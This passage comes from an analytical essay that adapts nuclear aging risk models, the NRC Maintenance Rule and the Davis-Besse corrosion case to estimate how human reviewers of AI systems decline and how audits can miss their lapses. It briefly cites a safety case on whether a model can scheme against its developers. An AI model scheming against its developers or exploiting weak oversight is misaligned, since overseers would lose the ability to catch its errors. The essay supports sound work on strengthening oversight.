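| Test coverage | Share of pump failures that the test finds | Share of lapses that the audit finds |
| Age | Years of wear | Years without real practice at finding errors |
| Aging factor | Yearly rise in the pump's failure rate | Rise in the lapse rate for each year without practice |
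| Maintenance | Overhauling the pump | Retraining, or rotation to other work |
| Maintenance effectiveness | Share of wear that the overhaul removes | Share of lost practice that the retraining restores |

The hidden failure is the best match, because a reviewer who approves everything produces the same record as a careful reviewer who has had nothing to reject.

Reviewers often decline gradually, and may skim for months before they stop reading. The Markov model that Vesely and Rezos used for equipment could represent this with a "degraded" state between working and failed, but adding that state would require estimating more rates.

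Test coverage needs more care with people than with pumps, because people can change their behavior when they know they are being tested. A reviewer who has stopped checking but knows the date of an audit can start again that morning and stop in the afternoon, so an announced audit could have a coverage close to zero for the failure it is meant to find.

For two of the terms, the effect can change sign. Testing a pump can damage it, whereas an audit with planted errors may give a reviewer practice, in which case it is partly maintenance. Suppose there were no retraining, but each quarterly audit removed 20% of the reviewer's effective age. Under the age setback rule, the average age would settle at

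0.25 × (1/0.2 − 1/2) = 1.1 years

This is about the same as with a yearly retraining course that removes 60%. Auditing still takes time away from real work, which would limit how often it was worthwhile, but the limit would be higher than for a pump with the same failure rate.

Use also has opposite effects on pumps and reviewers, because running wears a pump down while encountering real errors keeps a reviewer in practice. If a developer makes an AI system more reliable, its reviewers encounter fewer errors and may age faster. Worse oversight would then cancel part of the safety gained from the better system. A standard PRA treats the frequency of the initiating event and the failure probability of the barrier as separate inputs, so an analyst would have to add this link.

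Rotating reviewers also differs from replacing equipment, since a new pump usually needs only a short burn-in period to become fully reliable. A new reviewer is attentive but does not yet know what the AI system's errors look like, so an organization that rotates its staff too often would keep them all on the early part of the bathtub curve, where the failure rate is still falling.

A lapse also has different consequences in oversight than in a reactor. A reactor may need its emergency pump once in ten years, whereas a reviewer may face a dangerous error every week. At that rate, a lapse that began halfway between two quarterly audits would let through six or seven errors in a row before the next audit. The average miss probability gives the right number of missed errors over a long period but doesn't show this clustering, which matters if several errors close together do more damage than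 the same number spread over the year.

### A worked example

In this example, one reviewer must approve everything an AI system does. The numbers are invented to show how the calculation works. When paying attention, the reviewer misses 5% of dangerous errors. The reviewer initially lapses into approving everything without checking at a rate of 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, and each year of effective age adds 0.1 to that rate. Quarterly audits catch every lapse, and the reviewer then goes back to checking. The reviewer also takes a yearly retraining course with an effectiveness of 0.6.

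As with the pump, the chance that a lapse is under way at a random moment is λT/2. If retraining follows the age setback rule, the reviewer's effective age settles at an average of 1/0.6 − 1/2 = 1.17 years. The lapse rate is then 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.17 = 0.317 per year, and the chance that a lapse is under way is 0.317 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.04. Adding the 0.05 for errors that even an attentive reviewer misses gives a miss probability of 0.09.

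The table compares this with other assumptions, averaged over the twelve months around the reviewer's tenth anniversary in the job.

| Assumption | Effective age (years) | Lapses per year | Chance that a lapse is under way | Miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aging | – | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.08 |
| Yearly retraining, age setback | 1.2 | 0.32 | 0.040 | 0.09 |
| Yearly retraining, age reduction | 4.3 | 0.63 | 0.079 | 0.13 |
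| No retraining | 10.0 | 1.20 | 0.150 | 0.20 |

Under age setback, the miss probability stays near 0.09 for as long as the retraining continues. Under age reduction, it reaches 0.13 after ten years and keeps rising. To tell which model applies, an organization would have to follow the same reviewers through several rounds of retraining, because a single before-and-after test of its course could not distinguish the two.

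The audits in this example are unrealistically good. Suppose that they find only 60% of lapses, and that the rest stay hidden until a much more thorough examination every three years. Even in the favorable age setback case, the chance that a lapse is under way becomes

½ × 0.317 × (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 3) = 0.21

and the miss probability rises from 0.09 to 0.26. Running the same audits every month would bring it down only to 0.25. Raising their coverage to 90% would bring it down to 0.13. Martón and colleagues found the same pattern for their valve.

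The calculation also assumes that retraining makes future lapses less likely but doesn't get reviewers who have already lapsed to start checking again. If it did both, no lapse could last longer than a year, and the miss probability would be about 0.14 instead of 0.26. Nuclear plant operators face a similar question when they decide whether an overhaul includes a full test of the component, but it is much harder to observe whether retraining has restored a person's checking.

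The formulas use straight-line approximations that overstate the larger figures. An exact calculation gives 0.18 instead of 0.20 for the reviewer without retraining, and 0.23 instead of 0.26 for the one with poor audits. These differences hardly matter because the inputs would be so uncertain in practice.

Now suppose two people review every action and their lapses are independent. With perfect audits, both miss the same error 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.8% of the time. With the poor audits, both miss it about 7% of the time. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts missed errors to about an eleventh with perfect audits, but only to about a quarter with poor ones. If both reviewers had their thorough examination on the same day every three years, their hidden lapses would be most likely at the same times, and the 7% would rise to about 8%. Staggering the dates would avoid this. All these figures assume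 that nothing causes both reviewers to lapse together.

Many of these differences would not show up in the bands used by Wisakanto and colleagues. Miss probabilities of 0.05 and 0.09 both fall between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, while 0.13, 0.20 and 0.26 all fall in the next band up. Ten years without retraining would therefore move this reviewer up one band, as would replacing perfect audits with poor ones. An analyst who needed only the right order of magnitude might reasonably leave aging out, but one choosing between more audits, better audits and more retraining would have to include it.

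The effect of aging in the model depends almost entirely on the aging factor, which is also the hardest input to estimate. If the factor were 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten years without retraining would raise the miss probability only from 0.08 to 0.09. Even with no aging, poor audits raise the miss probability from 0.08 to about 0.19. The ten-year forecasts therefore fail if the aging factor is badly wrong, but the advice to improve an audit's coverage before its frequency still holds.

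## View: monitor and restore oversight, and do not forecast its decline

Nuclear operators have mostly managed aging without ten-year forecasts. They test and inspect their equipment, repair or replace what has degraded, and update the plant's PRA with recent failure rates. *Challenges and Opportunities to Implement Advanced Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA) Approaches* (Brinkman, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) summarized an IAEA project on newer kinds of risk assessment. It reported that aging PSA had recently been used only in research and demonstrations, although the methods had long been available. A full aging PSA takes more work than an ordinary one, and its supporters still had to show that the benefits justified the extra work.

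An organization could manage the people who review its AI systems in the same way, by regularly testing the reviewers against a set standard instead of relying on a long-term forecast of their performance.

### The Maintenance Rule

American regulation treats aging differently in active parts, which move to do their job, such as pumps, and passive parts, which do not, such as pipes, cables and concrete walls. *Aging Management and Life Extension in the US Nuclear Power Industry* (Gregor and Chockie, 2006) explains that the NRC relies on its Maintenance Rule for active parts and reviews long-lived passive parts when a plant renews its license.

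The Maintenance Rule is section 50.65 of the NRC's regulations. The NRC issued it in 1991, and it took effect in 1996. It requires maintenance to be effective but leaves the choice of tasks to the operator, who works through five steps:

1. Identify the equipment that matters to safety, including ordinary equipment whose failure could shut down the reactor or disable a safety system.
2. Set goals for its performance or condition that reflect its importance to safety and, where practical, experience at other plants.
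3. Monitor the equipment against those goals. The operator can skip this for equipment that preventive maintenance demonstrably keeps reliable. In practice most equipment starts in that group and moves to closer monitoring if it performs badly.
4. Take corrective action when equipment misses a goal.
5. Review the whole program at least once per refueling cycle, and at least every 24 months. The review must balance the failures that maintenance prevents against the time that equipment spends out of service for it.

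The NRC later added a requirement to assess and manage the extra risk before taking equipment out of service for maintenance.

None of these steps needs an aging factor. If a pump wears out faster than expected, it should miss its goal and get attention sooner.

However, counting failures is a slow way to notice wear in a reliable component. The emergency pump in the earlier examples had a failure rate of 0.04 per year, so it had an 89% chance of running three years without a failure. If wear tripled the rate, the chance would still be 70%. Plants therefore also pool records from similar components and measure signs of wear such as vibration. A reviewer's failures are easier to monitor, because an organization can insert known errors into the reviewer's work far more often than a plant could reasonably start an emergency pump.

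### Aging management programs and the living PRA

A pipe can lose half its wall thickness and still carry water, so its operating record is weak evidence of its condition. For passive parts, plants run aging management programs. Each program specifies which parts staff inspect, how and how often they inspect them, how much damage is acceptable, and what they do if they find more. For example, flowing water and steam gradually thin the walls of carbon steel pipes. According to *Development of a Dynamic, Plant Condition-Dependent Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Lewandowski, Denning and colleagues, 2014), all plants now have a program for this problem. They identify the vulnerable stretches, then either inspect them periodically or replace them with more resistant steel.

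Reviewers have more in common with the pipe than with the pump, since their daily record of approvals also says little about their condition.

The NRC's first License Renewal Rule, in 1991, required operators to identify every mechanism by which their equipment aged. Gregor and Chockie describe that version as too open-ended and broad. The revised rule concentrates on the harmful effects of aging, whatever causes them. An organization could likewise set a limit on missed errors without knowing whether boredom, workload or lost skill caused them, although it would need to know the cause to choose a remedy.

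A living PRA is one that the operator keeps up to date with changes in equipment, procedures and failure data. It still usually leaves out what inspectors find inside pipes and welds, and Lewandowski and colleagues complain that a PRA "only goes skin deep". They propose a model that predicts how damage will progress, compares the prediction with each new inspection, and corrects itself if the two disagree. Their proposal is a concept with one case study, but it shows that monitoring and modeling can work together.

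Their model includes the rate at which staff find and repair flaws:

repair rate = (P × D) / (I + R)

P is the probability that an inspection includes the flawed part, D is the probability of then detecting the flaw, I is the time between inspections and R is the repair time.

The same formula shows how easily an audit program could cover too few reviewers. Suppose an organization audits a fifth of its reviewers each quarter, an audit has a 60% chance of revealing a lapse, and retraining takes two weeks. The repair rate is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.41 per year, so the average lapse lasts almost two and a half years. If the organization audited every reviewer each quarter, the average would fall to about six months.

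### A twenty-year forecast for a Canadian reactor

*Incorporating Ageing Effects into PSA Applications* (Vrbanic, Szikszai and Basic, 2014), the study that the CNSC commissioned, is a good test of long forecasts because its analysts tried to make one for a whole plant. They started from the existing PSA of a CANDU reactor, a Canadian design, and let its failure rates rise for twenty years from 2012, when the plant restarted after a refurbishment.

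They used the linear aging model and the age reduction rule for maintenance. The plant had very little data on how its failure rates changed with age, so they took most of the aging rates from other reactor designs and adjusted them to the plant's own average failure rates. For active parts, they capped the rise in failure rates at 15% per year because they assumed staff would notice and correct anything faster. They also added cables, concrete structures and some piping that the original PSA had left out.

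| Accidents per million years | At restart | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage, reactor at power | 10.9 | 14.6 | 18.5 |
| Severe core damage, reactor shut down | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| Severe core damage, total | 17.8 | 21.7 | 26.2 |
| Large release of radioactivity | 0.154 | 0.177 | 0.202 |

The total frequency of severe core damage rose by 22% in ten years and 47% in twenty. Large releases rose by 15% and 31%.

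The most visible change was in the risk from losing the service water that cools the plant's equipment. This loss accounted for 21% of the core damage risk during power operation at the start and 32% after twenty years, mainly because aged cables could then also cut off an essential power supply. But the analysts had no real failure data for the cables and warned that their assumed failure rates might be too high.

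The shape of the aging curve made little difference. With an exponential curve instead of a straight line, the twenty-year rise was 59% instead of 47%. The effectiveness of maintenance mattered far more. The main calculation assumed that maintenance removed 90–95% of the aging of active parts and 50–75% of the aging of passive ones. When Vrbanic and colleagues lowered these ranges to 40–80% for active parts and 20–50% for passive ones, the core damage frequency at power rose about tenfold in twenty years. Under the age reduction rule, active parts age four to six times as fast with the lower range as in the main calculation.

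The forecast therefore depended mostly on how well people would look after the plant until 2032. Vrbanic and colleagues concluded that accurate long-term projections were not possible and that their results were only an indication. They cited *Aging data analysis and risk assessment*, the NRC report that used one reactor's maintenance requests. It advises against extending aging rates more than about three years ahead, because human interventions are unpredictable unless they are already planned. This is a deeper problem than the poor data Beckjord warned about in 1992, because even perfect data on wear would not let analysts predict what managers will decide to repair.

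The same objection applies to reviewers, probably over a shorter period. An organization can change their workload, training or tools at any time, and it may replace the AI system they review within months.

### Evidence from well-maintained plants

If good maintenance keeps failure rates flat, there is no need to forecast a rise. An international working group looked for signs of aging in active components and compared studies from France, Sweden, Finland, Japan, the United States and the United Kingdom. *Evidence of Aging Effects on Certain Safety-Related Components* (Magleby, Atwood and colleagues), the group's report, which the NRC republished in 1996, reports a "tentative consensus" that active components generally do not present an aging problem where maintenance is effective.

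In Sweden, the failure rates of containment spray pumps fell or showed no trend. In Finland, most types of motor-operated valve failure held steady or became rarer, although internal leaks increased. Japan's older plants had lower failure rates than its newer ones.

The main exceptions came from the Bugey plant in France. Its 6.6-kilovolt circuit breakers failed more often after several years of service, but the failure rate returned to its earlier low level after staff repaired the worn parts. The failure rate of the plant's relays rose about fivefold in ten years. Local monitoring found both problems. A forecast based on national averages could have missed them, because neither appeared at the other French sites in the study.

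These results are encouraging about maintenance, but they don't rule out wear in the components. Under the age setback rule, maintenance can hold the failure rate steady while wear continues. The countries also chose which studies to submit, and the collection was not a comprehensive survey. Brinkman and colleagues add that a lack of strong evidence for aging may only mean there is too little data to detect it. An organization that doesn't test or retrain its reviewers also can't take reassurance from results for equipment that was tested and maintained.

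The NRC has become confident enough in aging management to propose that renewed licenses could last up to 40 years instead of 20 (*Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, 1 July 2026). According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the proposal would also allow but not require applicants to use risk-informed methods for their aging reviews, so it would not make aging PSA standard practice.

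The agency says it made the proposal because operators are already finding and fixing aging problems in time. It was also carrying out a presidential order to reconsider how long renewed licenses last, so the proposal was not based only on the evidence. The agency's reasoning also carries a risk that Barrett and colleagues described for AI, that a good record leads people to check less. Operators would still have to manage aging, but they would go longer between the reviews at which they have to prove that they can.

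### Limits and triggers for reviewers

A Maintenance Rule for AI oversight would start with a performance limit. Suppose an organization wants its reviewers to miss no more than 10% of dangerous errors. It plants 20 known errors in each reviewer's work every quarter and investigates anyone who misses three or more.

A reviewer with a true miss probability of 5% would trigger an investigation about 8% of the time by chance. A reviewer whose miss probability had risen to 20% would trigger one 79% of the time, and would probably be caught within two quarters. A lower threshold would catch more real declines but waste more time on false alarms. The organization can work this out without knowing how fast reviewers decline.

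It should also decide in advance what happens after a trigger. The reviewer might get retraining or a lighter workload, and a second person might check the riskiest cases until the reviewer passes a new test. If several reviewers cross the limit in the same quarter, the cause is more likely something they share, such as a new AI system or a higher quota, and retraining them one by one would not fix it.

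### Safety arguments that expire

If a developer's argument that an AI system is safe relies on people catching the system's errors, the argument should lapse unless someone repeats the measurement of how well people catch them.

Nuclear regulation has a close precedent. Licenses were originally limited to 40 years for economic reasons, but some engineering calculations also assumed 40 years of use, such as estimates of how much heating and cooling a metal part would go through. To renew a license, the operator has to show that each of these calculations still holds, extend it to cover the extra years, or show that the operator will manage the aging another way. Gregor and Chockie list the review of these "time-limited aging analyses" among the main changes in the revised License Renewal Rule.

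For an AI system, the expiry date could be calculated from the safety margin. Suppose a safety argument holds only if the miss probability is at most 0.15, the latest test measured 0.09, and the organization thinks the miss probability could rise by at most 0.05 per year. The argument should then expire after (0.15 − 0.09) / 0.05 = 1.2 years, or sooner if the test result is uncertain. This calculation does assume a rate of decline, but only as a cautious upper limit over a short period.

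An expiry date alone is not enough, because a reviewer's job can change suddenly. The argument should also expire if the developer replaces the model, gives it new powers or sharply increases the number of cases per reviewer. Wisakanto and colleagues already combine dates and events in their triggers for a new assessment. In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals against its developers' wishes. That kind of argument needs renewing when the model becomes more capable, but an argument that relies on human review can fail even if the model doesn't change.

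### The case for keeping a model

Those who would model aging reply that monitoring alone cannot tell an organization how often to test or which barrier to restore first.

An organization can usually decide how often to test from a current failure rate, as long as it keeps updating that rate. For the reviewer in the earlier worked example, with quarterly audits and yearly retraining, one more year of aging would raise the miss probability only from 0.09 to about 0.10. An organization that re-estimated the rate every year could ignore aging between estimates without much harm. But over ten years without retraining, the same aging factor more than doubled the miss probability. A current rate is therefore little help in choosing between measures such as yearly retraining and regular rotation, whose benefits would take years to appear.

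Choosing which barrier to restore first is harder without a model, because the barrier with the worst test results may not be the one whose decline adds most to the risk. The modelers argue that rankings can be useful even if the forecasts behind them are poor. *Feasibility Study for Applicability of Ageing PSA Model Results* (Poghosyan, Nitoi and Šimić, 2014) gives this argument mixed support.

Analysts added aging to the probabilistic safety assessment of Unit 2 of Armenia's nuclear plant, assuming that nobody would replace or modernize any major equipment. The estimated core damage frequency rose eightfold between the unit's 25th and 40th years, from 85 to 693 per million years, and reached 11,800 by year 45. The analysts described this last rise as 120-fold, but the figures in their table give 17-fold. They set the 45-year result aside and concluded that such forecasts were adequate only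 for periods under 15 years, about the length of the failure record they were based on.

Adding aging changed the priority of only 3 of the plant's 17 planned safety improvements. It moved 6 of 22 systems into a different category for testing and maintenance, 3 of them into a stricter one. The changes for individual components were very large. For example, the switch for one valve in the emergency spray system contributed to 0.05% of the core damage frequency at 25 years and 16% at 40.

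So a model without aging would have overlooked that switch. But the switch became important because the analysis extended an exponential trend, which raised the failure probability of such switches from about 1 in 10,000 to 6 in 100. Poghosyan and colleagues note that such electrical equipment is easy to replace. A sensible operator would replace it, so the forecast would have been useful even though it would never come true.

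The stable list of improvements is weaker evidence than it looks. The priorities came partly from a fixed international ranking of safety problems, and the analysts sorted the risk results into only four broad groups. They also compared a model with aging to one without it, which doesn't show whether a ranking would stay the same if the aging rates were wrong.

Rough estimates can rank barriers reliably only when the estimates are far apart. If each barrier's estimated contribution to risk could be three times too high or three times too low, two barriers are certain to be in the right order only if their estimates differ by more than a factor of nine. If the gap were that wide, an analyst could use rough aging rates to decide that the reviewers of an AI system's commands need attention before the people who audit its old logs, but could not use them to rank ten similar review teams.

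Vrbanic and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for nuclear plants, using recent operating data to find the parts most likely to add risk in the next few years and then checking whether their maintenance is adequate. The model helps plants choose which parts to check, but the decision to repair a part still depends on its measured condition.

Both the model and the monitoring rely on managers to act on the results. A short-staffed manager may keep a reviewer working after a failed test, raise the limit, or postpone the next audit. Nuclear plants have had this problem too. At Davis-Besse in Ohio, for example, signs of severe corrosion went unheeded for years.

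## View: erosion belongs to the organization, not to a barrier

Systems safety is a school of accident research that studies how whole organizations keep or lose control of a hazard. Its researchers object to aging models because, they argue, a single pressure such as a budget cut or a deadline weakens the barriers, the tests of those barriers and the people who read the test results. For example, when a manager postpones an audit because the team is short-staffed, the shortage has probably affected the reviewers too. An analyst who gave each barrier its own aging factor would be treating one process as several, and would be relying on data from the organization that is in decline.

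### How organizations drift

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described people at work as free to choose how they do a job within limits on cost, workload and safety. Beyond these limits, the company fails, the staff cannot cope, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push the work away from the cost limit, and staff looking for easier methods move it away from the workload limit. Both movements tend to bring it closer to the safety limit, although nobody has decided to be less safe.

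Backup barriers can hide this movement, because in a plant with several barriers someone can breach one without any visible effect, and nobody learns from it. How far one person can safely go also depends on what people in other departments have already done, which they usually cannot see. Rasmussen therefore expected the defenses of such systems to "degenerate systematically through time" wherever cost pressure dominates.

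One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, harbor design, schedules and crew working patterns all contributed, and each made sense to the people making it. Rasmussen thought that if an extra safety measure had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have triggered it later.

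That last claim is very hard to test. Researchers also study these organizations because they had accidents, but nearly every organization is under cost pressure and few have disasters. The international comparison of active components found flat or falling failure rates at many nuclear plants, even though those plants also had limited budgets. So drift is a tendency that good management can resist. Rasmussen likewise thought safety campaigns could hold work back from the limit, but only while the organization kept them up.

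The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a less obvious process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Engineers analyzed each case, concluded that the seals still had enough margin, and came to treat the damage as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their rules, but their idea of an acceptable result changed. A fixed performance limit offers little protection against this, because the people who apply the limit can also reinterpret it.

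Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objects to modeling accidents as chains of failures. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she treats safety as a control problem. Every controller, whether a person, a program or a regulator, acts on a model of the process it controls. Accidents happen when that model is wrong or the controls are inadequate, even if no part breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines. The sensors and software both worked as specified, so a fault tree that lists only broken parts would miss this cause.

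### A steady audit record

The reviewer in the earlier worked example shows how one pressure could escape notice. With yearly retraining, this reviewer lapsed 0.317 times a year. Suppose that quarterly audits find 90% of lapses, and that the rest stay hidden until a thorough examination every three years. The audits then find

0.9 × 0.317 = 0.285 lapses per year

and the chance that a lapse is under way at a random moment is about 0.08.

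Now suppose the organization cuts its budget. A heavier workload raises the lapse rate by half, to 0.476 per year. The auditors have less time too, so their coverage falls to 60%. They now find

0.6 × 0.476 = 0.285 lapses per year

The audit record has not changed, but the chance that a lapse is under way has risen to roughly 0.3. The thorough examination would reveal the decline, unless the same budget cut delayed that examination.

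These figures are invented, and the two effects would cancel exactly only by coincidence. But as Rasmussen wrote, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," and the record will understate the decline whenever test coverage falls along with performance.

### Corrosion at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy operated Davis-Besse, a pressurized water reactor in Ohio. In early March 2002, during a shutdown for refueling, workers were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes that carry the control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. As they withdrew their machine, the nozzle tipped over, though more than six inches of steel should have held it in place.

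The steel next to the nozzle was gone, leaving a cavity of about 20 to 30 square inches that reached through the lid to a thin stainless steel lining. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure, but it was now doing so and had begun to bulge and crack. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, called the damage the most serious safety issue in the American nuclear industry since Three Mile Island in 1979. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) cites a preliminary NRC estimate that the lid would have failed after another 2 to 13 months of operation.

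The cause was boric acid, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle, and the acid had eaten into the lid. The industry and the regulator had known about the cracking and the corrosion for years. But in 1993 the industry's safety assessments concluded that inspectors would see acid deposits long before the damage became dangerous, and the NRC agreed. Tests had shown that acid solutions could remove up to four inches of steel a year, but engineers generally expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals.

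The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* describes how the plant's staff dealt with the signs of a leak:

- **Air coolers.** Boric acid coated the coolers inside the containment building, and staff cleaned them 28 times between November 1998 and May 2001. As soon as one cleaning ended, the responsible engineer filed the request for the next.
- **Radiation monitors.** These were part of the system for detecting leaks. Acid and rust clogged their filters, which put them out of service hundreds of times from 1998 to 2002. Staff moved the sampling points to cleaner air and installed temporary filters to clean the air itself. FirstEnergy also asked the NRC to relax the rule that could force a shutdown when monitors were out of service, and the NRC agreed in November 1999.
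- **Inspections of the lid.** Staff could see only about 50–60% of it through small holes at the edge. The deposits grew from one refueling to the next. On the inspection video from 2000, staff sound astonished and speak of "mountains" of boron. They washed the lid but left deposits near the center, and the paperwork recorded the job as completed "without deviations".
- **Better access.** In 1990 the plant's engineers proposed cutting larger openings for inspection and cleaning. Managers cancelled the project in 1992, revived it in 1994 and then deferred it at least 11 times.

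Production pressure influenced these decisions. Outage schedules limited how much of the lid the staff cleaned and how many leaking flanges they repaired, and cost was the main reason for delaying the new openings, according to GAO. The staff put great effort into treating the symptoms, and this work became so routine that they stopped seeing the underlying leak as a problem, much as Vaughan described.

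Two earlier incidents at the plant itself were also warnings. In 1992 the plant put off repairing a leak for about a year because staff expected negligible corrosion, and the acid ate more than an inch into the metal. In 1998 acid corroded the nuts on a valve. Some of the people who later inspected the lid attended a one-hour training session that was part of the response.

How fast the cavity grew is still in dispute. FirstEnergy's first investigation concluded that the nozzle had probably leaked for six to eight years. A later analysis, which the NRC learned of in 2007, suggested that the cavity could have formed in a few weeks. FirstEnergy had commissioned that analysis for an insurance dispute, so the company had an interest in the result. Even if the later analysis is right, the blocked inspections, the clogged monitors and the deferred openings had gone on for years.

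### The regulator's part

The NRC had many of the same signs but did not connect them. Its inspectors knew about the coolers, the filters and the unexplained loss of water. The loss was about 0.06 gallons per minute until 1998, then rose as high as 0.8, and stayed between 0.15 and 0.25 after staff repaired a faulty valve. Nobody pursued it because it was below the legal limit of 1 gallon per minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons per minute.

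The NRC was saving effort too. It considered FirstEnergy a good performer, and it inspected good performers less. A senior post responsible for the plant was vacant for long periods. To gain efficiency, the agency closed the office that studied operating experience across the industry in 1999. Inspectors had rarely used the procedure for inspecting corrosion control programs because other work took priority, and the agency dropped it in 2000.

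In 2001 another plant found dangerous cracks running around its nozzles. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by December 31 or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. By GAO's account, NRC staff concluded in September that the plant met only one of the agency's five safety principles, and later doubted even that one. The agency drafted an order to shut the plant, but then accepted a compromise date of February 16.

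The NRC's Inspector General found in December 2002 that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the delay. The agency's chairman, replying for all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003), called the finding incorrect. He pointed out that the expert staff had unanimously seen no significant safety concern in waiting until February, and that the nozzle cracks proved to be within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion, so he considered it unfair to judge the decision by it. He accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner. GAO found nothing in the agency's records to support or refute the Inspector General's view of the motive.

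The case for drift holds whatever the motive was. Meserve's defense is that the staff correctly analyzed the danger they were considering. But they missed the danger that mattered, and earlier cuts in inspection and research had made them more likely to miss it.

### Two estimates of the same risk

In late 2001 the NRC estimated how much risk the delay would add. It put the frequency of a cracked nozzle breaking off at 1 in 50 per year and the chance that this would lead to core damage at 1 in 370:

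0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year

The agency estimated the added risk of core damage over the seven extra weeks at about 5 in a million, although seven weeks' share of the yearly figure is closer to 7 in a million. NRC officials later denied having used the 5 in a million estimate, but it appears in the assessment they sent to FirstEnergy. The yearly figure would have roughly doubled the plant's core damage frequency, and it was more than five times the largest increase the agency generally accepted under its guidance. Nuclear engineers who advised GAO considered even this figure too low, mainly because it left out corrosion of the lid.

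The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) recalculated the risk for the year before the discovery. Its analysts used expert judgments of the cavity's possible size and growth rate to calculate how often the lid would have burst.

| Size of break | Standard frequency (per year) | Estimate with the damaged lid (per year) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 340-fold |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 375-fold |
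| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 6,000-fold |

The analysts also included two other faults that came to light during the long shutdown. After a large break, emergency pumps would have had to recirculate water from a sump at the bottom of the containment building. Loose paint and debris could have clogged the sump, and debris in the water would have wrecked some of the pumps. The most likely path to core damage was a large break followed by a clogged sump. Multiplying the analysts' best estimates for the break, the clogging and the failure to restore the flow gives

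0.03 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0048

With the other paths included, the added probability of core damage over the year was 0.006. A seven-week share of that is about 160 times the 2001 estimate. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier analysts, who did not know about the sump or the pumps.

With a sound lid, the same path would have had a probability below one in a million, so the bad sump alone would hardly have mattered. Beckjord found the same joint effect in his pair of valves. But not all of the faults came from drift, because the pump fault was an original design error and part of the sump problem dated from the plant's construction.

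### What an aging PSA would have shown

An aging PSA might well have singled out the nozzles. The industry already knew that cracking increased with operating time and temperature, and when it ranked plants on that basis, Davis-Besse was among the most vulnerable. The NRC also predicted crack growth well.

The model would probably have missed the cavity. Analysts can only assign an aging factor to a process they think is happening, and they believed that dry crystals did no harm. They would also have needed values for test coverage and maintenance effectiveness. They would likely have taken them from the plant's procedures, which called for removing the acid deposits, and its work records, which showed a cleaning without deviations. Both sources would have made the model too optimistic.

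Even an accurate coverage figure could have misled them. Staff could see 50–60% of the lid, so an analyst might have entered a coverage of 0.55. If each inspection had an independent 55% chance of finding a leak, three in a row would all miss it only 9% of the time. But staff saw the same outer part of the lid each time, so they would miss a leak near the center at every inspection.

Plotting the plant's own data would have revealed a warning, since cooler cleanings, monitor failures and water loss all rose steeply from 1998. FirstEnergy had set itself a limit of 0.75 gallons per minute for the water loss under the Maintenance Rule, and the loss exceeded it in April 1999. Staff repaired the faulty valve and the loss fell below the limit, but they did not find out why it was still three to five times its old level. The case is therefore a problem for those who would rely on monitoring, as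 well as for the modelers.

### Putting the organization into the calculation

Risk analysts can address this by adding the organization to the PRA. Davoudian, Wu and Apostolakis proposed one method for nuclear plants in *The Work Process Analysis Model (WPAM)* (1994). They start from routine processes such as corrective maintenance, in which staff prioritize, plan, schedule and carry out a job, then return the equipment to service. The analyst identifies which organizational factors, such as communication or training, affect each step, and rates the plant on them. If two components in the same cutset depend on the same weak step, the model no longer treats their failures as independent.

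Suppose that two components each fail on 1 demand in 100. If they are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000. Now suppose that poor maintenance planning causes 30% of the first component's failures, and that when planning is poor the second fails on 1 demand in 10. Given that the first has failed, the chance that the second fails too is

0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.037

so both fail on 3.7 demands in 10,000. (These are invented figures, and the published method derives its values from ratings of the plant.)

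The Norwegian offshore industry developed a simpler approach to predict leaks of oil and gas. In *Barrier and Operational Risk Analysis of Hydrocarbon Releases (BORA-Release)* (2006), Aven, Sklet and Vinnem begin with the industry's average probability for each failure. They grade the installation from A (the best in the industry) through C (average) to F (the worst) on each factor that influences the failure, and give each factor a weight. The weights add up to 1. Then

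revised probability = average probability × sum of (weight × multiplier)

The multiplier is 1 for a grade of C. Experts choose the multipliers for A and F, and those for the other grades are interpolated linearly between these values.

The same method could adjust a reviewer's miss probability. Suppose that the average is 0.09, that the best organizations achieve a third of that, and that the worst have three times as much. An invented organization might look like this:

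| Factor | Weight | Normal grade and multiplier | Grade and multiplier under cost pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 0.5 | C, 1.00 | F, 3.00 |
| Training | 0.3 | C, 1.00 | E, 2.33 |
| Supervision | 0.2 | B, 0.67 | E, 2.33 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.93 | 2.67 |
| Miss probability | | 0.084 | 0.24 |

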